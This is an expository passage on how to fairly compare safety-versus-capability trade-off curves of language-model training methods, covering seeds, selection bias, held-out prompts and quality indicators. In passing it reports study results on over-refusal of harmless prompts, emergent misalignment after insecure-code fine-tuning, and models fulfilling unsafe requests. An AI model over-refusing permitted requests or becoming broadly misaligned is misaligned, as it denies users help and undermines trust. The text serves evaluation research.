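To correct for this, they selected 210 solutions from every final population and compared only those. The selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever solution increases the hypervolume most. MOEA/D-Tch with the largest population still came first, and the averages hardly changed, so its lead did not depend on having more solutions to count. Ishibuchi and his co-authors then selected 210 from all the solutions that each run had evaluated, including those it had discarded. MOEA/D-Tch now did well at every population size, because it had been finding good solutions that a small population failed to keep.

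Set size mattered little in that experiment because 100 well-chosen solutions covered almost as much as 5,985. Safety sweeps are far smaller (six models for PLC, eight for *BSO*), so each model affects the curve more. The simplest precaution is to fix the same number of settings for both methods in advance. If one sweep is already larger, researchers can select an equal number of models from each by the same rule, though selecting on noisy scores introduces its own bias.

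*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) presents PALM, a method that searches for a small set of models that together serve users with different preferences. The paper compares PALM with evenly spaced preference weights at each set size. PALM stayed consistently ahead with new fine-tuning seeds, though they changed how long the search took.

### Range, tuning and training time

Curve B from the earlier example has no model with a safety above 0.85. Either the method cannot produce one, or nobody tried a strong enough setting, and the curve looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, it is better to keep raising each method's setting until safety stops improving or the model becomes useless. Using the same numerical range for both methods doesn't help, because a refusal weight of 0.9 in one method and a penalty of 30 in another have no common scale. At the other end, every method's curve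 can include the starting model, which needs no further training.

A wider range also increases the hypervolume. On BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers about safety, Tan and colleagues found that PLC had about 31.7% more hypervolume than RiC, but its curve was more than twice as wide (1.4 against 0.6 on their measure of spread). Some of PLC's lead may therefore come from models at the extremes of its curve. Comparing the curves only over the range where both have models would show how much.

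Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Guo and colleagues chose EvoPref's internal parameters in preliminary tests, while the four standard methods they compared it with shared one learning rate. The main score was the share of 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeded 60%. EvoPref scored 74.3%, 78.2%, 80.1% or 82.5%, depending on the initial size of its random changes. The best competing method, another evolutionary algorithm, scored 78.2%, so EvoPref would have scored lower with one of those four sizes and tied with another. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trial runs and counts those runs toward its budget.

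Even when every method gets the same budget, the size of that budget can change which one looks best. In another of Ishibuchi's experiments, on a problem with seven objectives, one of three versions of an algorithm was the best before the 20th generation and the worst after the 50th. Ishibuchi and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms at two or three stopping points at least, because no single one is fair to every algorithm.

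Training time can also be a setting that moves a language model along the trade-off. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. In some of their runs, longer training reduced over-refusal but increased harmful answers.

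### Checkpoints as points

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that researchers save during training. López-Ávila and colleagues saved one after each of 12 epochs (passes through the training data) and plotted epochs 1, 4 and 12 of a run as a path on the trade-off graph. A developer could release any of these checkpoints, so each can count as a point on the curve. But a single run with 12 checkpoints has 12 chances to contribute a good point, so the comparison is fair only if the other method's checkpoints are considered too.

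Checkpoints also cannot replace runs with new seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned open models to write insecure code. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated questions. For each run that showed the problem, they looked for the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 96.6% of the task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75.1%. A researcher who had only the better run could save a checkpoint at every step and still wrongly conclude that stopping early reliably sacrifices almost none of the task learning.

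### Joining the points

Most plots connect the points of a sweep, and the shape of the connecting line implies which trade-offs are achievable. A staircase relies only on the measured models. For each required safety level, it shows the highest capability measured among models that meet it, so the line runs flat up to each model and then drops.

A straight line between two points claims that a developer can get intermediate scores by using both models. Suppose the developer sends each request to model 1 with probability q and otherwise to model 2. If the models' safety scores are s₁ and s₂ and their capability scores c₁ and c₂, the average scores are

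safety = q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₂

capability = q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₂

As q goes from 0 to 1, these averages move along the straight line from model 2 to model 1. This requires no further training, but the developer has to run two models.

The choice affects the comparison between A and B:

| Required safety | A, staircase | B, staircase | A, line | B, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
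| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.733 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.633 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.567 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | no model | 0.50 | no model |

At a required safety of 0.80, B's lead shrinks from 0.15 on the staircases to less than 0.02 on the lines. At 0.85, A leads. Sending a third of requests to A's model at (0.75, 0.70) and the rest to its model at (0.90, 0.50) gives average scores of (0.85, 0.567), which dominate B's safest model. The two methods remain incomparable, but much of B's apparent strength in the middle came from a gap in A's settings.

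Straight lines also reduce the advantage of a denser sweep. If A had one more model at (0.82, 0.62), A's capability at a required safety of 0.82 would rise by 0.12 with the staircase but by only about 0.013 with straight lines.

The line is valid only for averages over single requests, because someone who can resend a refused request will eventually reach the less safe model. The staircase is the right choice for a safety score that counts the worst of many answers.

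Training at an intermediate setting would produce a new model, whose scores could fall above or below a straight line between the points. A rewarded soup, which averages model parameters, is also a new model. A smooth curve through the points is only a guess at the scores that intermediate settings would produce.

### How much repeated runs differ

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated the same fine-tuning with new seeds. López-Ávila and colleagues measured both safety and capability, using three mixtures of training data and two seeds for each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the two runs after 12 epochs. The figure for unsafe answers is an average over three benchmarks of harmful requests.

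| Training data | Unsafe answers | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 70.0% ± 2.3 |
| Refusals plus the model's own helpful answers | 20.6% ± 1.1 | 3.0% ± 0.3 |
| Refusals plus another model's helpful answers and borderline harmless requests | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 9.0% ± 0.3 |

On these averages all three mixtures are on the trade-off curve, but the one with borderline requests is barely on it. Models trained on it refuse more harmless prompts than models trained on the own-answers mixture, and it stays on the curve because their rate of unsafe answers is 1.5 points lower. The two own-answers runs differ from each other by the same amount. If both had come out slightly safer, the own-answers mixture would have been better on both measures, and the borderline mixture would have dropped off the curve.

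Across all 12 epochs, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers and 8.0 points for XSTest. The XSTest difference is twice the gap between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that benchmark. López-Ávila's team cautions that two seeds are too few to estimate the variance robustly.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used five seeds, which gives a fuller picture of safety, though not of capability. It fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary instructions and tested them on 440 unsafe requests after each of five epochs. Every combination of model and instruction set became more harmful than the starting model. In the case with the widest range across seeds, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range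 suggests a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The typical figure is probably lower, because this was the most extreme case and its range may include some noise from sampled answers.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three small models on each of 25 datasets (the text a model first learns from). They then gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples, making 150 models in all. Their results imply that the rate of failing to refuse harmful requests has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between safety training seeds and about 2.7 points between pretraining runs on the same data. Comparing two datasets using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models from each dataset.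 Safety researchers usually start every run from the same pretrained model, so their replicates leave out the variation between pretraining runs.

Capability scores sometimes vary less between training runs. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), scores from three seeds of a small Gemma 4 model had standard deviations of at most 1.2 points, and only 0.1 on one version of MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on a range of language tasks and found standard deviations from about 0.3 to 4.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test. Because these figures differ so much, researchers have to measure the variation for their own method and benchmark.

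To measure how much a method's results vary between seeds, every training stage has to be rerun with each seed. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) used several training stages but repeated only the last one with three seeds. The accuracies were 67.2%, 67.7% and 69.2%. The paper notes that these figures do not measure the variation of the full process, because all three runs shared the earlier stages.

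If the standard deviation between runs is two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than 5.5 points in one comparison out of twenty. Averaging three runs of each method lowers that threshold to 3.2 points. Both thresholds apply to one setting of each method and exclude measurement error in the scores.

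Studies that train each model only once usually do so to save computing time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trains 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and says that more seeds would have required substantially more computing time. *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be safe without refusing too much, sampled answers five times from the same trained models instead, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. The error figures in *Beyond Compromise* also measure variation between test prompts, not between training runs.

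Repeating a whole sweep is still possible at moderate scale. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on eleven data mixtures with five training procedures, and repeated everything with three seeds. Three runs at one setting give a poor estimate of the variation, so the paper combines the settings by averaging their variances and taking the square root. For a sweep of eleven settings, the combined estimate has 22 degrees of freedom instead of two. It describes each setting well only if the settings vary by similar amounts. That may not hold for a safety sweep, because rates near zero tend to vary less. In López-Ávila's runs, the standard deviation on XSTest was 2.3 points for the mixture that refused 70% of harmless prompts and 0.3 for the two that refused less than 10%.

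## Bias from selecting the best-looking models

Some models are on a measured trade-off curve because they were trained well, and others because measurement error made them look better than they are, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The models on the curve are therefore worse on average than they look, even if every score was unbiased before the models were compared.

### The best of several equal models

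Suppose ten models each answer 90% of harmless prompts, and a researcher tests each one on its own sample of 250 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.9 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking model will score about 92.9% on average, even though it will average 90% on new prompts, like the others.

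Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that it is greatest when many candidates score about the same. A model that really is ten points ahead of the rest would win almost regardless of the noise, so its score needs hardly any correction.

Testing every model on the same prompts reduces this bias because the models then share part of the error. Under Wang's rule of thumb for paired scores, the shared error accounts for about half the variance, which would reduce the excess from 2.9 points to about 2.1.

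Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small test set. The tasks were question classification, banking queries and school mathematics, but the selection step is the same as in a safety sweep. The final score on 16 test questions exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts, starting from a strong prompt and selecting on 16 questions. GEPA's reported gains were 25.0 points on each of two tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

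### A curve made of noise

With two axes, noise can create the appearance of a trade-off where none exists. Take ten identical models again, with independent errors on safety and capability, and rank them by measured safety from highest to lowest. The safest-looking model is always on the curve. The next one is on the curve only if its capability score beats the first one's, which has a probability of 1/2. In general, the model in place k needs the highest capability score of the first k models, which has a probability of 1/k. Leaving ties aside, the expected number of models on the curve is

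1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

These points must slope downward, because a point higher on both axes would dominate the other. The curve shrinks to a single point only when the same model happens to lead on both axes, which occurs one time in ten. With 250 prompts per axis and true rates of 90%, the safest-looking model appears on average at 92.9% safety and 90% capability, and the most capable-looking one at 90% safety and 92.9% capability. On a plot, these two points look like a modest trade-off between safety and capability.

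*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) studies the same count for random points in any number of dimensions. If the coordinates are independent and continuous, the result doesn't depend on the shape of their distributions. For n points and two objectives, the count grows like the logarithm of n, and it grows faster with more objectives. If a researcher adds a third score, such as mathematics, about five of the ten identical models will be on the curve.

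| Identical models compared | Excess of the best score (90% rate, 250 prompts) | Models on the two-axis curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 points | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.5 points | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.3 points | 4.5 |

The bias cancels out when researchers compare two methods only if both methods had the same number of chances at a high score. If one team tests five models and another tests twenty, and all 25 are equally good, the second team's best score will be about 1.3 points higher on average. Extra checkpoints add less bias than separate models do, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other.

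One way to recognise a false curve is to check the order of the settings along it. In a real sweep, a stronger safety setting should usually give a safer and less capable model, so the points line up by setting, whereas in a curve made of noise their order is random. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) explicitly predicted that if the quantity they were adjusting had no real influence, the results would show no relation to the setting. They found that low settings gave models that refused often and high settings gave models close to the starting point.

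### Three errors and their cost to the user

*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) describes three errors that noise causes. Hunter and colleagues described the first two in earlier work.

An error by inclusion puts a model on the curve even though another model truly dominates it. More data doesn't always rule this out. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that the set of models that look optimal on a sample includes good approximations of all the truly optimal ones, but also shows that this set can include models that are close to optimal on some objectives and not on others.

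The reverse error, exclusion, occurs when a model that belongs on the curve gets an unlucky score, appears dominated, and is left out. In safety work, this can lead researchers to overlook a useful setting, because they rarely retest models they have ruled out.

An error by selection happens when a user picks the wrong model from the curve, which is possible even if the curve contains exactly the right models. Suppose a developer needs 85% safety and picks the most capable model that appears to reach it. If that model's true safety is 82%, the developer has missed the target, although a slightly less capable model on the same curve may have met it.

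Branke measured the loss from these errors by adding random noise of up to ±η to each objective for a set of solutions with known true scores. The usual measure in this test was R2, which averages the best available score over many simulated users with different priorities (lower is better). In Branke's noise-aware version, nR2, each user chooses a solution by its noisy scores, but the average uses that solution's true score.

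| Noise η | R2, from the noisy scores | nR2, true value of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 |

As the noise increased, R2 improved by 45% while the users' actual results got about 3% worse. The real loss was larger on another pair of measures, which are based on distance from the true curve. The ordinary version improved from 6.42 to 4.23, while the noise-aware version worsened from 6.44 to 8.32. This is one small example, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to language models. Their direction should carry over, because a team that tests its models on fewer prompts gets noisier scores and therefore a better-looking curve.

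Scoring the solutions only by their true values would also hide the problem. Every row of the table contains the same solutions, so their true scores stay the same no matter how much the noise misleads the people choosing among them.

A language model's true scores are unknown, but scores on fresh prompts are unbiased estimates of them. *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) applies this idea to hypervolume by assuming that users choose a solution by its scores on the selection data and then get its performance on new data. The difference between this hypervolume and the ordinary one measures how much the whole curve was overestimated. *Genetic algorithms for multi-omic feature selection* (2026), which compares methods for predicting cancer survival, reports both the hypervolume on new data and the overestimation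 for each method.

### Choosing on one set of prompts and reporting on another

The most direct remedy is to divide the prompts into a selection set and a reporting set before testing any models. Researchers use the selection set to decide which models are on the curve, then test those models on the reporting set and publish the new scores. Being lucky on the selection prompts doesn't make a model more likely to be lucky on the reporting prompts.

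Some of the selected models will usually be dominated on the reporting set. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing them brings the bias back, because it filters the models a second time by noisy scores and discards models that a user relying on the selection scores might well have chosen. Removing them also rewards a method for submitting as many models as possible, since the models are then selected on the reporting set.

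Feurer and colleagues keep all the selected models and draw two curves from their scores on the new data. The optimistic curve contains the models that no other selected model dominates, and the pessimistic curve contains the models that dominate no other selected model. If no selected model dominates another on the new data, the two curves are identical. They tried this on a random forest and a linear classifier, which they tuned by random search to predict credit risk. The table gives the hypervolume (higher is better).

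| Classifier and number of settings tried | Selection data | New data, pessimistic | New data, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| Random forest, 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Linear model, 200 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| Linear model, 500 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

After 200 settings, the random forest had the larger hypervolume, since even its pessimistic value was above the linear model's optimistic value. After 500 settings, the ranges overlapped and neither model was clearly better, although the random forest's score on the selection data had gone up. A longer search cannot worsen the curve on the selection data, but it can make the results on new data less certain.

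*The Safety Operator* applies held-out testing to safety and over-refusal. Dherin's team optimised the safety instruction placed before each request to a small version of Google's Gemma 3, without retraining the model. They tried 16 values of a weight that controlled how strongly the optimisation suppressed the instruction's effect on harmless requests. They split 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests equally between optimising, choosing checkpoints and the final test.

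One version of the method produced no checkpoint that improved on both axes, so Dherin and colleagues selected the ten that came closest. On the selection prompts, each raised over-refusal by at most 1.5 points compared with the original instruction. On the test prompts, the increases ranged from 1.05 to 1.89 points, and six of the ten exceeded 1.5 points, so most would have failed a developer's strict limit at that level. The excess was small, and none of the ten increases differed significantly from zero. All ten checkpoints also still reduced harmful answers significantly, by 3.4 to 4.7 points.

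The bias was more serious where the search was broad. In a version that kept the instruction fairly readable, 65 of 747 checkpoints looked better than the original on both axes, but only 31 of them still did on the test prompts. Each of those 31 is weak evidence on its own, because a checkpoint counted as confirmed if both measured changes were in the right direction, however small. If its errors on the two axes are independent, a checkpoint no different from the original would pass about one time in four. Three of the 31 improved significantly on one axis, and none on both. In each of two other versions, 10 of 11 such checkpoints were confirmed.

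Held-out prompts can also reveal a drop in performance much larger than chance would explain. Dherin's team optimised every part of a longer instruction and tested eight selected checkpoints on new prompts. Six of them raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 17 to 45 percentage points compared with the original instruction, because the optimisation had overfitted the prompts used for selection.

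Splitting the prompts makes estimates from each set less precise. If a researcher divides XSTest's 250 harmless prompts in half, the standard error of a 90% rate on the reporting half is 2.7 points instead of 1.9. A small reporting set removes the average bias but leaves individual estimates imprecise. When Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. Once someone uses the reporting set to make a choice, it is no longer fresh.

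An alternative is to keep all the prompts together and use wider confidence intervals. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among all the candidates. For the best of ten models, the interval then extends 2.81 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. On 250 prompts that is ±5.3 points, about the same as an ordinary interval from 125 fresh prompts. However, the corrected interval is still centred on an inflated score. Fresh prompts give an unbiased score, but for a model chosen with half the data. For a whole curve, the correction has to cover both scores of all ten models, which takes 3.02 standard errors. Zrnic and Fithian's own method gives a narrower interval for a single winner when few other models score close to it, and approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead.

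### How often a model stays on the curve

A bootstrap shows how much the curve depends on which prompts are in the benchmark. The researcher draws 250 prompts at random from the original 250, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and does the same for the other axis. The researcher then recalculates every model's scores on these prompts and removes the dominated models. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the percentage of repetitions in which each model was on the curve.

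Each repetition has to use the same prompts for all the models, so that their scores stay paired. It also has to keep all the answers to a prompt together. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning tests by resampling whole problems with all of their sampled answers.

The percentage is easy to interpret when a model's place on the curve depends on its lead over one other model on one axis. A model that leads by two standard errors of the difference stays on the curve in about 98% of draws, compared with 84% for a lead of one standard error and 69% for half a standard error. A plot could use a fainter marker for a model with a narrow lead, such as the borderline-request mixture in López-Ávila's experiment, than for a model that appears on the curve in nearly every draw.

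Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, use a related idea to decide which settings to try next. A search that treats noisy scores as exact keeps trying to improve on points that scored well by chance, and in their example it found a curve whose points were clumped together. Their method draws many plausible versions of the true scores, finds the curve in each and averages over them. The points on the curve it found were well spread. Researchers who add settings to a sweep after seeing the first results also risk chasing scores that were high by chance.

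The bootstrap doesn't remove the winner's curse. The redrawn scores centre on the measured ones, so a model that scored high by luck also scores high in most draws, and the percentage of draws that put it on the curve comes out too high. If a researcher repeatedly tested ten identical models on new prompts, each would be on the curve only 29% of the time, but a bootstrap from one set of results would give the luckiest model a much higher figure. Bootstrap percentages can show that a curve is unstable, but correcting its height requires fresh prompts.

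### Luck in training

Testing on new prompts cannot correct for a lucky training seed. A model that came out unusually well because of the order of its training examples really is that good, so it will do well on new prompts too. This is a problem for claims about the training method, because another run at the same setting would probably be worse, but not for a developer who wants to release that particular model.

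A formula that Hu and Tang borrow from quantitative genetics shows how much of the excess remains. Suppose ten settings are equally good on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, and the researcher measures each model on its own 250 prompts with a standard error of 1.9 points. The two sources together give a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the best of the ten models will look 4.2 points better than its setting deserves. The share of this excess that persists on new prompts is the training variance divided by the total variance:

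2² / (2² + 1.9²) ≈ 0.53

Testing on fresh prompts therefore removes about 2.0 of the 4.2 points and leaves the other 2.2. Reporting the best of several seeds creates a similar but smaller excess. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.7 points in this example, even if the scores contain no measurement error.

To remove both kinds of luck, researchers have to retrain the selected settings with new seeds, test the new models on the reporting prompts, and leave the runs they used for selection out of the published curve.

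## Quality indicators: summarising a curve in a number

Curves A and B are incomparable, so dominance cannot show which method to choose. A quality indicator can help because it turns a curve, or a pair of curves, into a number. *Performance indicators in multiobjective optimization* (2021) reviews 63 of them. The main ones give conflicting results for A and B, and the reasons for the conflict matter more than any single result.

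The curves again, as (safety, capability):

- Curve A: (0.60, 0.80), (0.75, 0.70), (0.90, 0.50)
- Curve B: (0.70, 0.75), (0.80, 0.65), (0.85, 0.55)

### Capability at a required safety level

The simplest indicator is the capability of the best model that meets a safety requirement t:

C(t) = highest capability among the models with safety of at least t

As in the earlier comparison, C(0.80) is 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B, and only A has a model that qualifies at t = 0.90.

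Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, give an example where ignoring a requirement like this leads to the wrong choice. Two methods each produce several suites of software tests, which differ in cost and in how much of the code they cover. The second method scores better on eight common indicators, and its hypervolume is 0.77 against 0.43. But a team that insists on full coverage should choose the first method, which achieves it at a cost of 450, compared with 500 for the second. The paper recommends removing every solution that fails the requirement before comparing the rest.

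A safety requirement of 0.80 leaves one model on A and two on B. A's model is the safest of the three, but both of B's are more capable, so a developer who values safety beyond the minimum still faces a trade-off. C(0.80) compares the curves by capability alone. It also does not depend on most of each curve, so removing B's models at 0.70 and 0.85 would not change the result.

### Hypervolume

With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set of points weakly dominates, bounded by a reference point. If the reference point is (0, 0), the region is everything under the staircase, and its area is a sum of rectangles:

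A: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.66

B: 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.6175

The height of the staircase at each safety level t is C(t). Hypervolume from (0, 0) is therefore the average of C(t) over all requirements from 0 to 1, counting zero where no model qualifies. A's lead of 0.0425 breaks down as follows:

| Required safety | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.60 | +0.0300 |
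| 0.60 to 0.85 | −0.0125 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | +0.0250 |

Most of A's advantage comes from requirements below 0.60, which few developers would set. Between 0.60 and 0.85, B has the higher average capability, 0.67 against A's 0.62.

The models at the ends of a curve can strongly affect its hypervolume. A would fall behind B without its safest model (hypervolume 0.585) or its most capable one (0.60), but would still lead without its middle model (0.63). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that a single extreme solution can greatly increase hypervolume even if users have little interest in it. The size of this effect depends on the reference point.

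A difference in hypervolume is also hard to translate into a benefit to users. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that a gain in hypervolume need not mean a significant gain in expected utility, the average benefit to users with different priorities.

### Expected best utility

Suppose each user gives safety a weight w between 0 and 1, gives capability the remaining weight, and chooses the model with the highest weighted sum:

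utility = w × safety + (1 − w) × capability

The indicator that *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls expected utility averages each user's best utility over a population. It belongs to the R2 family, in which researchers choose both the form of the utility function and the distribution of users.

On curve A, users with w below 0.40 choose the most capable model, those with w above about 0.57 choose the safest, and the rest choose the middle one. On B, the switches come at 0.50 and 0.67. Integrating over w gives these averages:

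| Users | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety weights spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.777 | 0.758 |
| Safety weights spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.726 | 0.730 |

B is better for users with a safety weight between 1/3 and 0.6, apart from a tie at exactly 0.5. A is better for everyone else. The better method overall therefore depends on how many users have weights in that range, which a plot of the two curves doesn't show.

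A weighted sum assumes that a point of safety is always worth the same amount of capability. A user with w = 0.3 would accept A's model at a safety of 0.60, however dangerous that is, because its extra capability makes up for the lost safety. Weighted sums also ignore some models that are on the curve. If A had another model at (0.82, 0.58), none of A's other models would dominate it, but no user would choose it because it would lie just below the straight line between its neighbours. *Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008) counts this as a disadvantage. Ignoring the new model is reasonable if the developer can split requests between its two neighbours, because a mixture of them would then dominate it.

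The usual alternative is Tchebycheff utility, which judges a model by its larger weighted shortfall from an ideal. With a perfect model at (1, 1) as the ideal, the user minimises

loss = the larger of w × (1 − safety) and (1 − w) × (1 − capability)

In the Tchebycheff version, which is what R2 usually means, a very good capability score cannot compensate for poor safety. Averaged over all weights, the loss (lower is better) is 0.143 for A and 0.162 for B, so A is ahead. For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, it is 0.153 for A and 0.148 for B, so B is ahead. Changing the mix of users therefore reversed the ranking, though changing the form of the utility function did not. Branke found that this version of R2 could improve when noise made the users' actual results worse.

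The standard R2 calculation averages over a finite list of weights. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator*, derive the exact integral for two objectives, which can be computed in one pass through the sorted models. In their example, about 1,000 weights approximated the integral well. *Computing the Integral R2 Indicator by Perspective Mapping and Box Decomposition* (2026) covers the exact version for more than two objectives.

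These calculations use the best model on the curve for each user. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scores the model a method produces when given the user's weights. This is more realistic for methods such as Reward in Context, where users state their priorities in the prompt and may not get the best trade-off the model could offer.

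### The epsilon indicator

The additive epsilon indicator measures how far one curve is from matching another. For curves X and Y, ε(X, Y) is the smallest amount that must be added to every safety and capability score of X for X to weakly dominate Y.

To calculate ε(A, B), we find, for each model of B, the model of A that needs the smallest shift to match it. For B's model at (0.80, 0.65), this is A's model at (0.75, 0.70), which is capable enough but 0.05 short on safety. B's other two models also require a shift of 0.05, so ε(A, B), the largest of the three shifts, is 0.05. The same calculation in the other direction gives ε(B, A) = 0.05.

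The additive indicator therefore ranks A and B equal. The multiplicative version gives the smallest factor by which one curve's scores must be multiplied to match the other curve. A needs a factor of 1.10 to match B, while B needs about 1.07 to match A, which slightly favours B. A's factor is 1.10 because the capability gap between (0.90, 0.50) and (0.85, 0.55) is 0.05, which is 10% of 0.50.

Epsilon bounds the worst-case loss. If ε(A, B) is 0.05, a user with a weighted-sum utility loses at most 0.05 by having A's models instead of B's. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* notes that this bound gives no information about the expected loss. The bound can also be much larger than the real maximum loss. A weighted-sum user limited to A loses at most 0.01 compared with B, while one who is limited to B and cares only about safety or only about capability can lose the full 0.05.

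The guarantee doesn't cover a developer with a strict safety requirement. At a required safety of 0.80, A's best capability is 0.15 below B's. Epsilon is smaller than this gap because it also allows a shortfall in safety, so A's more capable model, with a safety of 0.75, counts as nearly good enough.

### Distance to a target curve

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how well a curve covers a target curve, ideally the best trade-offs that any method could achieve. It is the average distance from each point on the target to the nearest model on the curve being evaluated, so lower is better.

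Nobody knows the best achievable curve for a language model, so the usual substitute is to pool all the methods' results and remove the dominated models. For A and B, the pooled target contains all six models, and IGD is 0.035 for A and 0.042 for B.

Part of that difference is an error in the measure. The nearest model of B to A's (0.60, 0.80) is (0.70, 0.75), at a distance of 0.112. Most of that distance exists because B's model is *safer* than the target point. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, describe a corrected version by Ishibuchi and colleagues, IGD+, which counts only shortfalls:

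distance = √(shortfall in safety² + shortfall in capability²)

A shortfall is zero where the model equals or exceeds the target. With this correction, A and B tie at 0.025.

IGD+ still depends on the target. If a third method contributed one model at (0.72, 0.74), the pooled target would have seven points, and the scores would become 0.027 for A and 0.024 for B. B would then rank above A, although neither had changed. Li and colleagues give an example in which adding a third method reverses the IGD ranking of the first two, because the third method's solutions lie close to those of one of them.

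A published target can be worse than a pooled one. *Agentic Optimization* (2026), which tested language-model agents on engineering design problems, found that every method it tried dominated the 65-point target supplied for a car design problem, so it had to build a new target from its own runs. A perfect model at (1, 1) is a fixed target, but then only the model closest to it on each curve counts, and A and B tie again at a distance of 0.39.

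### Pareto compliance

An indicator should never contradict dominance. An indicator I for which higher values are better is *weakly Pareto-compliant* if I(X) ≥ I(Y) whenever X weakly dominates Y. It is *strictly Pareto-compliant* if I(X) > I(Y) whenever X is better than Y, so every improvement raises the number. Some papers use "Pareto-compliant" for the weak property and others for the strict one.

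| Indicator | Compliance | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at a required safety level | weak | the level |
| Hypervolume | strict, for models above the reference point on both axes | a reference point |
| Expected best weighted sum | weak | a distribution of weights |
| R2 with Tchebycheff utility, finite list of weights | weak | an ideal point and the weights |
| R2 with Tchebycheff utility, exact integral | strict | an ideal point |
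| Epsilon, measured against a fixed target | weak | a target curve |
| IGD | none | a target curve |
| IGD+ | weak | a target curve |

IGD, where lower is better, can rank a model above one that dominates it. If A's model at (0.60, 0.80) is the only target point, IGD is 0.112 for B's model at (0.70, 0.75) and 0.06 for a model at (0.60, 0.74). The second model gets the better score even though it is worse than B's on both axes. IGD+ ranks them correctly, with 0.05 for B's model and 0.06 for the other.

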